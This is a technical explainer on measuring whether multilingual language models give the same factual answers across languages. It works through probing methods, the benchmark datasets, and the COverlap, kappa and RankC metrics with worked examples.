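# Measuring and predicting whether multilingual language models recall the same facts in every language

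## What it means for a model to know the same fact in several languages

A multilingual language model is a single program trained to predict text in many languages. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong, to the same factual question in different languages. Researchers began measuring it around 2020, using small models and fill-in-the-blank sentences, and have since moved on to larger models that answer in free text. They study how often the answers agree and why some pairs of languages agree more than others. The usual proposed explanations are a common script, common descent, shared vocabulary and the size of the model.

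*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) starts with two prompts given to BLOOM-3b, an openly available model with three billion parameters. The model completed the first prompt correctly in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, but not in Hungarian or Greek. On the second, it gave the same wrong completion in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, while its Hungarian and Greek completions again differed from those three.

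Measured by accuracy, the share of questions in one language that the model answers correctly, the second prompt is just three failures. Measuring consistency shows that the three wrong answers are identical, which hints that the three languages draw on something in common inside the model. The BLOOM models were trained on 46 natural languages, according to *BLOOM* (2022), and *BLOOM+1* (2022) lists Greek among the languages they do not support, so a mismatch with Greek may show only that the model has learned very little Greek. It has learned some, since BLOOM-3b picks the right answer in Greek 20.1% of the time on the test set of Qi and colleagues, while blind guessing among about ten options would give roughly 10%. Qi and colleagues suspect that some text in unsupported languages slipped into the training data.

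A weak model's accuracy in each language is a poor guide to its consistency. On the same test, BLOOM-3b is right 54.7% of the time in English and 41.0% in Spanish. With those accuracies, its answers in the two languages could never agree, if it gets different questions right in each and its wrong answers never match. They could also agree on 86.3% of the questions, if it gets everything right in English that it gets right in Spanish and makes the same mistake whenever it fails in both. Higher accuracy leaves less room for disagreement. A model that is right 95% of the time in each of two languages must give the same answer to at least 90% of the questions, provided each question has one right answer.

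What a person learns from a model should not depend on the language of the question, but it still does in models newer than those in which researchers first described the problem. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled free-text answers from four openly available 2025 models (Gemma 3, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Maverick) and found that their factual answers were unstable across languages.

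The other reason to care is that a model's answers in different languages are evidence of how it stores knowledge. If a model stored each fact once, in a form independent of language, it should give the same answer in every language it can read. In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) tested mBERT, an early multilingual model trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias. In each of four languages, they asked it where the same set of things had been created. Its most frequent answer was Japan in English, Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch. They concluded that mBERT does not store knowledge about people and places in a language-independent way.

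That inference is reasonable for so strong a bias, but it can fail in both directions. Two languages can agree because the model learned the fact separately in each. They can also disagree even though the model has stored the fact, if it fails to produce the name in one of them. A consistency score cannot distinguish these cases without further experiments.

### Probing with a list of candidates

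Most of the early evidence comes from probing, which tests how a model completes a sentence that states a fact. Researchers split each fact into three parts: a subject (the People's Republic of China), a relation (has as its capital) and an object (Beijing). They write one template per relation, fill in the subject and leave the object blank, as in "The capital of People's Republic of China is __". They count the model as knowing the fact if it gives "Beijing" the highest probability.

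Whether the correct answer ranks highest depends on which candidates it is compared with. The first English tests ranked every word in the model's vocabulary, which works badly across languages. Kassner and colleagues noticed that when the sentence ends in "was born in __", the English model BERT predicts cities while mBERT predicts years, and both are grammatical. Grammar can also skew the ranking. In French, the preposition depends on the country ("à Chypre", "au Mexique", "en Inde"), so a template with one fixed preposition favours the countries that take that preposition.

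Their remedy was to have the model rank a candidate set, a fixed list of possible answers of the right kind. For answers longer than one vocabulary unit, average accuracy rose from 3% with a free choice to 17% with the list. The list prevents an error found in *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), which let the model answer freely. In roughly a quarter of the cases sampled for its error analysis in English, Spanish and Greek, mBERT just repeated the subject, completing "Malin Reuterwall plays with" as "the Reuterwall team".

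Qi and colleagues also use candidate sets. For "Steve Jobs worked for __", the candidates are Apple, Nintendo, Google, WWE, Alexandria, Germany, Yahoo, Berlin, BBC and Microsoft. Three of the ten are places, which a model can probably rank low without knowing anything about Jobs. A short list also hides what the model would have written on its own, which is one reason later work turned to free text. But because the model gets the same options in every language, researchers can compare whole rankings and not only first choices.

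### How a model scores a candidate

Before a model processes text, a component called the tokenizer splits it into subwords, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often parts of words. BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,680 subwords. BERT's tokenizer splits "chopsticks" into "chop", "stick" and "s". Even the same name can be split differently in different languages. mBERT's vocabulary contains "Hamburg" whole, but its tokenizer splits the French "Hambourg" into "Ham" and "bourg". A candidate's score therefore has to combine the probabilities of a varying number of subwords.

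Suppose a candidate c consists of the subwords s₁ to sₙ, and call the sentence with the gap q. For two of the three common designs of language model, Qi and colleagues use the same average:

score(c) = (1/n) × Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, q), summed over i = 1 … n

An encoder-only model such as mBERT or XLM-RoBERTa uses the text on both sides of a gap to predict what fills it. The experimenter inserts one gap for each subword in the candidate answer and records the probability of each subword in its place. An encoder-decoder model such as mT5 takes a sentence with a single gap and generates a filling of any length, one subword at a time, so the experimenter takes the probabilities from the generation step.

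Decoder-only models, the design of BLOOM and of most current chat models, have no gaps. They predict the next subword from what stands to its left, and in a sentence like "__ is the capital of France" nothing stands there. Qi and colleagues therefore insert the candidate and score the complete sentence q(c), which has l subwords:

score(c) = (1/l) × Σ log P(q(c)ᵢ | q(c)₁ … q(c)ᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 … l

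The words before the gap have the same probabilities whichever candidate fills it, so the ranking depends mainly on the candidate and on how well the rest of the sentence follows from it.

The score is an average because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each extra subword can only lower a plain sum. For example, one candidate might be a single subword with probability 0.2, and another might be three subwords with probability 0.5 each. The short candidate has the higher sum of natural logarithms (−1.61 against −2.08), but the long one has the higher average (−0.69 against −1.61). Averaging matters more in a multilingual test, because a city's name may be one subword in English and three in Greek. With a plain sum, the city's rank would change with the number of subwords, and the test would count a difference in tokenization as a disagreement about facts.

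Averaging also introduces a bias, because near-certain pieces raise the average of a long name. Once a model has produced "United", for example, the piece "States" is close to certain. When Jiang and colleagues let mBERT choose freely among answers of different lengths, averaging lowered accuracy from 13.7% to 8.6% in English and from 6.6% to 4.0% in Chinese. A fixed list of plausible candidates reduces the problem by ruling out long, empty phrases, but does not eliminate it.

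### The test sets and what they leave out

Most of the early work uses three multilingual test sets, all based on LAMA, an English collection of fill-in-the-blank facts from 2019. The first, X-FACTR, by Jiang and colleagues, covers 23 languages from 11 families. For each of 46 relations, they drew 1,000 subject-object pairs, favouring facts that occur often, from T-REx, which links facts from the public database Wikidata to sentences in Wikipedia. They wrote the templates by hand and added rules for inflection so that, for example, the Russian for "was born" takes a masculine or feminine ending to match the person. On average, native speakers judged 88% of the resulting sentences natural and correct, with a range from 81.9% in Russian to 97.9% in Spanish.

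Kassner and colleagues prioritized covering many languages. Their dataset, mLAMA, includes 53, with templates translated by Google Translate and entity names taken from Wikidata and Google's Knowledge Graph.

X-FACTR and mLAMA both have fewer questions in smaller languages, because many people, places and works have no recorded name in those languages and the corresponding questions are dropped. X-FACTR has 45,684 facts in English and 4,053 in Ilokano, a language of the Philippines. In mLAMA, the average language has 43% of the English facts. These gaps matter little for studying one language but a great deal for comparing two. Kassner and colleagues warn that raw accuracies are therefore not comparable across languages, and they divide each language's accuracy by mBERT's English accuracy on the same facts. By this measure, 32 of the 53 languages reach less than 60% of the English level.

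No such division makes scores for different pairs of languages comparable. Jiang and colleagues kept, for each pair, the questions available in both languages, so each pair was tested on a different set of questions. A model might give matching answers for 80% of famous facts and 20% of obscure ones, whatever the languages. A pair of large languages whose shared questions are half famous and half obscure would then score 50%. A pair that includes a small language, in which only the famous facts have names, would score 80%. The 30-point gap would come entirely from the difference in questions.

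Qi and colleagues removed the problem by discarding every question that was not available, together with all its candidates, in every language. What remains is BMLAMA, the "balanced" version, in two sizes:

| | BMLAMA-17 | BMLAMA-53 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 17 | 53 |
| Relations | 41 | 30 |
| Questions per language | 6,792 | 3,070 |
| Candidates per question (average) | 9.71 | 9.56 |

The table shows that using the same questions in every language removes more than half of them when the number of languages rises from 17 to 53. The remaining questions are also unlikely to be a representative sample, because a fact is kept only if its names exist in all the languages, which presumably favours well-known subjects.

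BMLAMA has other weaknesses that come from its source datasets. Kassner and colleagues built mLAMA by translating templates and names separately and then joining them, so a Slavic sentence may contain "Stockholm" in the wrong grammatical case. They thought this was harmless because in 14 languages mBERT did about as well with machine-made templates (24%) as with the hand-made ones of X-FACTR (23%). But *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found that translating whole sentences increased the number of facts decoder-only models recalled in most of the nine languages it tested. This newer finding is the better guide to current decoder-only models, and it suggests that part of the disagreement between languages on such test sets comes from ungrammatical sentences.

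*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) argues that BMLAMA-17 is poorly suited to decoder-only models for two further reasons: many of its blanks fall in the middle of the sentence, and many of its relations allow several correct answers. The paper's replacement, KLAR, turns the BMLAMA-17 material into questions that end in "The answer is:" and covers 20 relations, again in 17 languages.

The bias toward Western facts is harder to correct. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the facts they treated as universal are probably more relevant to the Western world. *DLAMA* (2023) found that mLAMA's facts were skewed toward Western countries, which favors English. With a more balanced selection from Wikidata, mBERT still recalled Western facts better than others, regardless of the prompt's language. Models trained only on Arabic or only on Korean did better on facts from their language's part of the world.

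BMLAMA probably makes models look more consistent across languages than they are, because it requires a name in every language and so includes fewer regional facts. Models can be expected to recall these facts in some languages but not others. Jiang and colleagues found that half of the facts mBERT recalled correctly were correct in only one language, and that these tended to be facts mentioned mainly in one language's texts. For example, given "Tencent QQ is developed by __", mBERT answered "QQ" in English but correctly named Tencent in Chinese.

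## Counting the correct answers two languages share

The simplest way to compare two languages is to mark the model's answers in each and count how many correct ones coincide. Jiang and colleagues did this for mBERT in 2020, and Qi and colleagues later called the ratio COverlap. It is the number of questions the model answers correctly in both languages, divided by the number it answers correctly in at least one:

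COverlap(l, l′) = Σ 1(cᵢ = oᵢ and c′ᵢ = o′ᵢ) / Σ 1(cᵢ = oᵢ or c′ᵢ = o′ᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the model's top answer to question i in language l, and oᵢ is the correct answer. Primes mark the corresponding answers in language l′. The function 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over all questions available in both languages.

The table below shows hypothetical answers from a weak model asked which company developed each of eight products. The choices are Microsoft, Apple, Google and IBM, and a tick marks a correct answer.

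| Product | Correct answer | English | Spanish | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | Microsoft | Microsoft ✓ | Microsoft ✓ | Microsoft ✓ |
| Word | Microsoft | Microsoft ✓ | Apple | Microsoft ✓ |
| Safari | Apple | Apple ✓ | Apple ✓ | Microsoft |
| Keynote | Apple | Microsoft | Apple ✓ | Microsoft |
| Chrome | Google | Google ✓ | IBM | Microsoft |
| Gmail | Google | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
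| AIX | IBM | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Db2 | IBM | Apple | Apple | Microsoft |

In English and Spanish, the model gets two products (Excel and Safari) right in both languages and five right in at least one, so COverlap is 2/5, or 40%. In English and Greek, it gets two (Excel and Word) right in both and four right in at least one, so COverlap is 2/4, or 50%. The English-Greek pair scores higher even though the model gives the same answer to every Greek question.

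Jiang and colleagues found low ratios for mBERT in every pair of languages. The highest was 34%, for English and Dutch. Of the facts that mBERT recalled correctly in at least one language, it recalled only 3% in more than five. For most of those, the answer was part of the subject's name, as in "IBM Connections is created by __", so the model could copy it from the question.

### How accuracy enters the score

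mBERT's accuracy was low even in English, and low accuracy pushes COverlap down by itself. Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly in one language and a share b in the other. If success in one language had no bearing on success in the other, the model would be right in both on a share ab, and right in at least one on a share a + b − ab. The expected score is then:

COverlap if independent = ab / (a + b − ab)

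The score is highest when the model answers correctly in its stronger language every question it answers correctly in its weaker one. If a is the larger accuracy and b the smaller, the model is then right in both languages on a fraction b of the questions and in at least one language on a fraction a. The score therefore cannot exceed b/a.

On the test set of Qi and colleagues, BLOOM-3b is right 54.7% of the time in English and 13.3% in Persian. These accuracies imply a COverlap of about 12% if the answers are independent and 24% at most. For English and Spanish (54.7% and 41.0%), COverlap would be 31% if the answers are independent and 75% at most. These four COverlap values are calculated from the published accuracies, not measured by Qi and colleagues. A COverlap of 24% would be the best possible result for English and Persian, but lower than expected for English and Spanish if the answers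 were independent. A ranking of language pairs by COverlap therefore partly reflects accuracy.

With one of the methods that Jiang and colleagues used to extract answers, mBERT was right 12.0% of the time in English and 8.6% in Dutch. At those accuracies, the correct answers would overlap by about 5% if they were independent, and could overlap by at most 71%. These figures are rough, because each accuracy is an average over relations and comes from that language's own set of facts. Still, the observed overlap of 34% is several times what independence predicts, so it is poor evidence that what mBERT knew in English was unrelated to what it knew in Dutch.

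A higher overlap than independence predicts is weak evidence of shared knowledge, because some questions are easier than others in both languages. For example, a model might answer 80% of the easy questions correctly in each language and none of the hard ones, with equal numbers of both kinds. Its overall accuracy is then 40% in each language. If its successes were independent across all questions, the overlap, meaning the questions it gets right in both languages as a share of those it gets right in at least one, would be 25%. But if they are independent only within the easy half, it gets 64% of the easy questions right in both languages and 96% right in at least one, an overlap of 67%. Famous facts, and answers that the model can copy from the question, could produce much of this effect without any transfer of knowledge.

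Accuracy also has the most influence on comparisons between newer models. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 decoder-only models on 2,619 facts from KLAR in 17 languages. They calculated COverlap, which they call by its general name, the Jaccard index, for all 136 language pairs. The last column below is again arithmetic and assumes that each model has its average accuracy in every language.

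| Model | Average accuracy | Average COverlap | COverlap if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 49% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 68% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 78% | 57% |

COverlap ranks all 12 models in the same order as accuracy does, apart from one tie in accuracy, so the ranking could have been predicted from accuracy alone. The measured overlap is higher than the independent value in every row, which means that a model's correct answers in two languages coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

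### Shared mistakes and lucky matches

COverlap doesn't count matching answers that are wrong. In the invented table, the model makes the same mistakes in English and Spanish about Gmail, AIX and Db2, so none of the three counts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is stricter than agreement, because answers must be correct as well as identical.

Top-answer agreement is the share of all questions on which the model's first choices in two languages match, right or wrong. In the table, English and Spanish match on five of the eight products, or 62.5%. English and Greek also match on five, but those matches are uninformative because the model's first choice is always Microsoft in Greek and happens to be Microsoft five times in English.

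Cohen's kappa, a statistic for measuring how far two human annotators agree, corrects for such matches:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs in each language. It is calculated by multiplying each answer's share in the first language by its share in the second and adding the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement equal to chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

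Microsoft makes up 5/8 of the English answers and 3/8 of the Spanish ones, and Apple makes up 2/8 and 4/8. The model never answers Google in Spanish or IBM in English, so those two companies add nothing to Pₑ. Pₑ is therefore 5/8 × 3/8 + 2/8 × 4/8 = 23/64, or 36%, and kappa is (0.625 − 0.359) / (1 − 0.359), or 0.41. Every Greek answer is Microsoft, so Pₑ for English and Greek is 5/8 × 1. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

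| Measure | English and Spanish | English and Greek |
|---|---|---|
| COverlap | 40% | 50% |
| Top-answer agreement | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0 |

COverlap is higher for the Greek pair, top-answer agreement is the same for both pairs, and kappa is higher for the Spanish pair. Kappa is the best measure in this case because the Greek answers do not depend on the question.

Real models differ in this way too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of political opinions, tested eight models on the same yes-or-no votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Grok and Qwen each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the votes. But Grok answered yes to between 6% and 17% of them, depending on the language, and Qwen to between 45% and 52%. At those rates, four unrelated answers would all match about 61% of the time for Grok and 12% for Qwen.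 Applying the kappa correction to the 83.3% gives roughly 0.57 for Grok and 0.81 for Qwen. The paper reports the 83.3% and the yes rates, and the other figures are calculated from them. Much of Grok's apparent consistency could come from its tendency to answer no.

Chance agreement matters less when the model picks from ten varied candidates, but it remains if the model has favourite answers. Researchers also have to calculate it separately for each kind of question. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to every question about a capital and "Apple" to every question about an employer, in both languages. If the two kinds are pooled in equal numbers, the expected agreement is 50%, the observed agreement is 100%, and kappa is a perfect 1. For the capitals alone, expected and observed agreement are both 100%, so kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

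Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, set kappa to 0 in that situation. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about everyday culture in eight languages. Many such questions have no single correct answer, so COverlap would not apply. They used a modified version of Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two annotators. Dropping unusable answers makes a model look more consistent than it is, so they treated each one as a separate category that cannot match any other answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* drops refusals, although Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

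When Resck and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, plain agreement rose, partly because the models repeated one answer more often. Kappa discounts that part of the gain, but it still rose for two of the three models, so the examples probably helped.

Some papers apply kappa to right-or-wrong labels instead of the answers themselves. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) labels each solution in each language this way and calculates Fleiss's kappa on the labels. This shows whether a model solves the same problems in every language, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. In the invented table, the model's answers about Db2 in English and Greek would count as agreement, even though one was Apple and the other Microsoft.

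### Which measure to use

COverlap is still in regular use for factual questions. Liu and colleagues use it, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) uses it to compare 11 languages with English on 1,197 facts. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) chose the same ratio in *MultiLoKo*, where models answer questions about local topics in 31 languages in free text. Counting shared mistakes would have required judging whether two wrong answers in different languages meant the same thing, which they considered infeasible. The ratio only requires marking each answer right or wrong, using a list of accepted answers in each language.

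Hupkes and Bogoychev compared answers to each question in its original language and in English. The best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.46, and the paper concludes that models have much to improve in transferring knowledge between languages. Gemini answered about 34% of the questions correctly in the original languages and 28% in English. With those accuracies, its score would be about 0.18 if correctness in the two languages were independent, and could be at most about 0.82. Its actual score is a little under halfway between these values, which supports the paper's conclusion, although the result is not as poor as "less than half" suggests.

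On the same benchmark, formatting problems can easily lower COverlap and look like missing knowledge. Qwen2.5 72B's COverlap fell from 0.40 to 0.08 after its developers trained it to follow instructions, and its accuracy fell from 20% to 3%. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute the weaker results of such chat models partly to false refusals and failures to follow the requested format. They left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of the comparison because they could not get it to answer in English in a form their program could read.

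COverlap is suitable for testing whether correct knowledge is available in both languages, or when researchers can mark answers but cannot match the wrong ones. It should be reported with the accuracy in each language, and preferably with the overlap expected if correct answers were independent and the maximum overlap those accuracies allow. Top-answer agreement is suitable for testing whether users who write in different languages get the same reply. It requires answers that researchers can match across languages, such as a translated candidate set. Accuracy limits this score too. BLOOM-3b's agreement can be at most 86.3% for English and Spanish, and at most 58.6% for English and Persian. Kappa is better for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where a model can get a high agreement score by habitually giving the same answer.

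*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports shared correct and shared incorrect answers separately for multiple-choice questions. This requires only one extra number and avoids having to decide whether shared mistakes should count. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) controls for correctness statistically, and *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures in only one direction, from correct English answers to the other language.

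All of these overlap measures use only the model's first choice. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) moved its top-answer scores to an appendix because they resembled those from RankC, which compares whole rankings of candidates. *PolyFact* (2026) uses RankC as its main measure because it covers more than the first choice.

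## Comparing full rankings of candidate answers: the RankC score

A model's first choices can differ between two languages even when its rankings are almost the same. Suppose it ranks Apple first and Microsoft second in English but reverses them in Spanish. Top-answer agreement counts this as a complete mismatch, just as it would if Apple came last in Spanish. RankC, a consistency score proposed by Qi and colleagues, distinguishes the two cases by comparing the order of all the candidates. The score doesn't depend on which candidate is correct, so a shared mistake counts as much as a shared right answer.

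### From two rankings to one score

The calculation starts with one question in two languages and the same N candidate answers in both. The experimenter sorts the candidates in each language from most to least probable. For every length j from 1 to N, the experimenter then takes the first j candidates in each language and works out what share of them the two lists have in common:

P@j = (number of candidates in the top j of both rankings) / j

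P@1 is 1 if the first choices match and 0 if they do not. P@N is always 1, because the complete lists contain the same candidates.

The next step combines these N values and gives the top of the ranking more influence. The model's own probabilities would not work as weights, because the same candidate has a different probability in each language. Qi and colleagues therefore chose weights that depend only on j:

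wⱼ = e^(N−j) / Σ e^(N−k), summed over k = 1 … N

Each weight is 1/e, or about 37%, of the one before it, and the division makes them add up to 1. The score for one question is the weighted sum of the overlaps, and RankC is the average of that sum over all the questions:

RankC(l, l′) = average over questions of Σ wⱼ × P@j, summed over j = 1 … N

In the paper's worked example, a model ranks three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*. Its ranking is Italian, English, Russian when queried in English, and Italian, Russian, English when queried in Spanish. The first choices match, although both are wrong.

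| j | Top j in English | Top j in Spanish | P@j | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | Italian | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | Italian, Russian | 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Italian, English, Russian | Italian, Russian, English | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.88. That looks like high agreement, but three candidates allow only six orderings, so it is easy to list every score that the Spanish ranking could have received against the same English one:

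| Spanish ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Italian, English, Russian | 1.00 |
| Italian, Russian, English | 0.88 |
| English, Italian, Russian | 0.33 |
| English, Russian, Italian | 0.21 |
| Russian, Italian, English | 0.21 |
| Russian, English, Italian | 0.21 |

With three candidates, two rankings that share a first choice score at least 0.88. The six scores average 0.47, which is what a model would get on average if its Spanish ranking were unrelated to its English one.

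### What unrelated rankings score

The chance level for a list of any length follows from the same formula. If two rankings are unrelated, a candidate in the English top j has a probability of j/N of also being in the Spanish top j. The expected value of P@j is therefore j/N, and the expected score is:

chance level = Σ wⱼ × j/N = (1 × w₁ + 2 × w₂ + … + N × w_N) / N

With ten candidates, the first five weights are 63.2%, 23.3%, 8.6%, 3.1% and 1.2%, and the last five total less than 1%. The sum in brackets is 1.58, so unrelated rankings score 1.58/10, or about 16%. With three candidates, the sum is 1.42 and the chance level is 1.42/3, or 47%, as before.

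The chance level matters because Qi and colleagues report RankC without one. They tested three models on BMLAMA-17, which has about ten candidates per question, and averaged the scores over all pairs of different languages. BLOOM-3b scored 25.2%, XLM-RoBERTa-large 32.0% and mT5-large 32.3%, which they call rather low consistency. Rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and identical rankings are 1, the same correction that kappa applies to top answers, lowers them to about 0.11 for BLOOM-3b, 0.19 for XLM-RoBERTa-large and 0.20 for mT5-large.

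The rescaling also widens the relative gap between the models. mT5-large's raw score is a little more than a quarter higher than BLOOM-3b's, but its rescaled score is nearly twice as far from chance as BLOOM-3b's.

### How much the first choice decides

The first choice has more influence than its 63% weight suggests. A candidate that comes first in both languages is also in both top-two lists, both top-three lists and so on, so it contributes to every P@j. With ten candidates, its total contribution is:

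w₁/1 + w₂/2 + w₃/3 + … + w₁₀/10 = 0.632 + 0.116 + 0.029 + … = 0.788

If the first choices match, two lists of six or more of the ten candidates must also share at least one other candidate, which adds 0.002 to the score. The score for the question is therefore at least 79%, even if the other nine candidates are in exactly opposite orders.

If the first choices differ, P@1 is zero and the first weight, 0.632, adds nothing to the question's score. The highest possible score is then 1 − 0.632, or 37%, which occurs when the top two candidates are swapped and the rest are in the same order, so that all the other overlaps are 1. The lowest score is 0.3%, when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

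No question with ten candidates can score between 37% and 79%. An average of 50% is always a mixture of questions on which the first choices match and questions on which they do not. This is probably why top-answer scores resembled RankC in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*

Qi and colleagues give a looser limit. If all the first choices match, P@1 alone contributes 63%, so they take that as the minimum score and suggest treating two languages as highly consistent from about that level. The limit is valid but doesn't count what the shared first choice adds to the longer lists. Two languages whose first choices always match would score at least 79%, so a pair that scores 63% must have different first choices on some questions.

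How many can be calculated. Let m be the share of questions on which the first choices match. Then, with ten candidates per question:

0.790m + 0.003(1 − m) ≤ RankC ≤ m + 0.368(1 − m)

With a RankC of 63%, the share of matching first choices can be anywhere from 41% to 80%, because many near misses can produce the same score as a smaller number of exact matches.

A single estimate of how often the first choices match requires an assumption about the lower ranks. The simplest is that they are unrelated. When the first choices match, the expected number of shared candidates in the top j is then 1 + (j − 1)²/9. Dividing by j and taking the weighted sum gives an average score of 83%. Completely unrelated rankings average 15.8%, and their first choices match one time in ten, so the average score when first choices differ is (15.8 − 0.1 × 83) / 0.9, or about 8%. The position of a reported RankC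 between 8% and 83% gives the estimate.

The table applies both methods to the three averages and to four pairs for which Qi and colleagues give BLOOM-3b's score. The last two columns are calculated assuming ten candidates for every question.

| Comparison | RankC | Possible share of matching first choices | Estimate if lower ranks are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-3b, all pairs | 25% | 0–32% | 23% |
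| XLM-RoBERTa-large, all pairs | 32% | 0–40% | 32% |
| mT5-large, all pairs | 32% | 0–41% | 32% |
| BLOOM-3b, English and Spanish | 52% | 24–66% | 59% |
| BLOOM-3b, English and Vietnamese | 49% | 19–62% | 55% |
| BLOOM-3b, English and Hungarian | 26% | 0–33% | 24% |
| BLOOM-3b, English and Greek | 24% | 0–30% | 21% |

The true shares of matching first choices are probably below the estimates, because the lower ranks are probably somewhat similar across languages, which raises RankC even when the first choices differ. As upper limits, the estimates still imply that BLOOM-3b gave different first choices on at least two thirds of the questions for an average pair of languages, and on at least a third for English and Spanish, one of its better pairs.

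### Comparison with counting correct answers

Qi and colleagues compared RankC with COverlap, the share of correct answers that two languages have in common, using the same three models and the same questions. They called a pair of languages highly consistent if its score was at or above the average for that model. Seven pairs were highly consistent under RankC but not COverlap, and three were highly consistent under COverlap but not RankC. In the seven pairs, one of the languages had low accuracy, which they take as evidence that RankC separates consistency from accuracy.

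The result fits the two formulas, because unequal accuracies cap COverlap, while matching mistakes raise RankC. But the test is weak. The two measures agree on all but ten of 408 classifications (136 pairs of the seventeen languages, in each of three models). No independent standard shows that the seven added pairs should count as consistent. Sorting pairs into above and below average also hides any changes of order within each group, where a better measure might differ most.

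RankC is independent of accuracy only in that its formula doesn't use the correct answers. If a model ranks the correct answer first in both languages, its first choices match, so a more accurate model tends to score higher.

### The choice of weights

Qi and colleagues also tried two gentler alternatives to the exponential weights on BLOOM-3b, one proportional to N − j, which falls linearly, and one proportional to (N − j)². They kept the exponential version because it made the most consistent pairs stand out best in their charts.

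That is a reason of presentation, but the exponential weights also have a more substantial advantage. The following figures, calculated for ten candidates, show how the choice affects the scale:

| Weights | Weight of P@1 | Chance level | Highest score if all first choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N − j | 20% | 37% | 80% |
| (N − j)² | 28% | 29% | 72% |
| Exponential | 63% | 16% | 37% |

With linear weights, two languages could disagree on the first choice for every question and still score 80%. That score would poorly reflect what users experience, since they normally see only the first choice. The exponential weights keep such a pair below 37% and leave more room between chance and perfect agreement. However, they also mean that RankC measures little beyond the first three or so candidates. With ten candidates, swapping the last two changes the score for a question by about 0.002 percentage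 points, compared with 63 for swapping the first two.

An older measure makes the choice explicit. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap for comparing lists such as the results that two search engines return for the same query. They wanted a measure that works when the lists are incomplete or share only some of their items, and that gives high ranks more weight than low ones. Its formula is:

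RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3 …

A_d is the number of items shared by the top d ranks of the two lists, divided by d, which is the same quantity as P@j. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. It can be thought of as the probability that a reader comparing the lists from the top continues to the next rank after each one.

RankC is rank-biased overlap with p = 1/e, cut off after N candidates and divided by 1 − e^(−N) so that the weights add up to 1. With ten candidates, the divisor is 0.99995 and makes no practical difference. Qi and colleagues name mean average precision, a standard score for search results, as their inspiration rather than rank-biased overlap.

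With RankC's persistence of 1/e, a reader stops after 1.58 ranks on average. Dividing 1.58 by ten gives the chance level for ten candidates, about 16%. With a persistence of 0.9, the reader would go much further down the ranking. For ten candidates, with the weights cut off and rescaled in the same way, P@1 would then have 15% of the weight and unrelated rankings would score 46%. Scores computed with different persistence values are therefore not comparable. Nothing about factual knowledge makes 1/e the right value.

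Webber and colleagues also showed how to compare lists when some items appear in only one of them. RankC doesn't need this, because the two lists in BMLAMA always contain the same items. A researcher who let the model produce its own list of likely answers in each language would need it.

### What the candidate list contributes

A chance level of 16% assumes that a model with no knowledge of the subject orders all ten candidates at random. In practice, such a model can still rule out answers of the wrong kind, such as the three places among the ten candidates for Steve Jobs's employer. Suppose a model knows nothing about Jobs but ranks the seven organizations above the places in both languages, with otherwise unrelated orders. The top seven ranks then contain only organizations, which raises the expected score to about 23%, close to BLOOM-3b's average of 25%.

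Some candidates may also rank high whatever the question is about. One BMLAMA question asks where Charles II of Spain was born and offers Toronto, London, Belgrade, Manchester, Naples, Brooklyn, Vienna, Istanbul, Geneva and Madrid. A model could order these cities by how often their names appear in its training data. If that order were the same in English and Spanish, RankC would be 100% whoever the question was about. Kappa partly corrects for this effect when comparing first choices, but RankC has no equivalent correction.

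Researchers could measure the effect directly by comparing the English ranking for Charles II with the Spanish ranking for a different person, using the same ten cities. The resulting score would show how much agreement comes from the cities and the wording. Only agreement above that score would be evidence of shared knowledge about Charles II.

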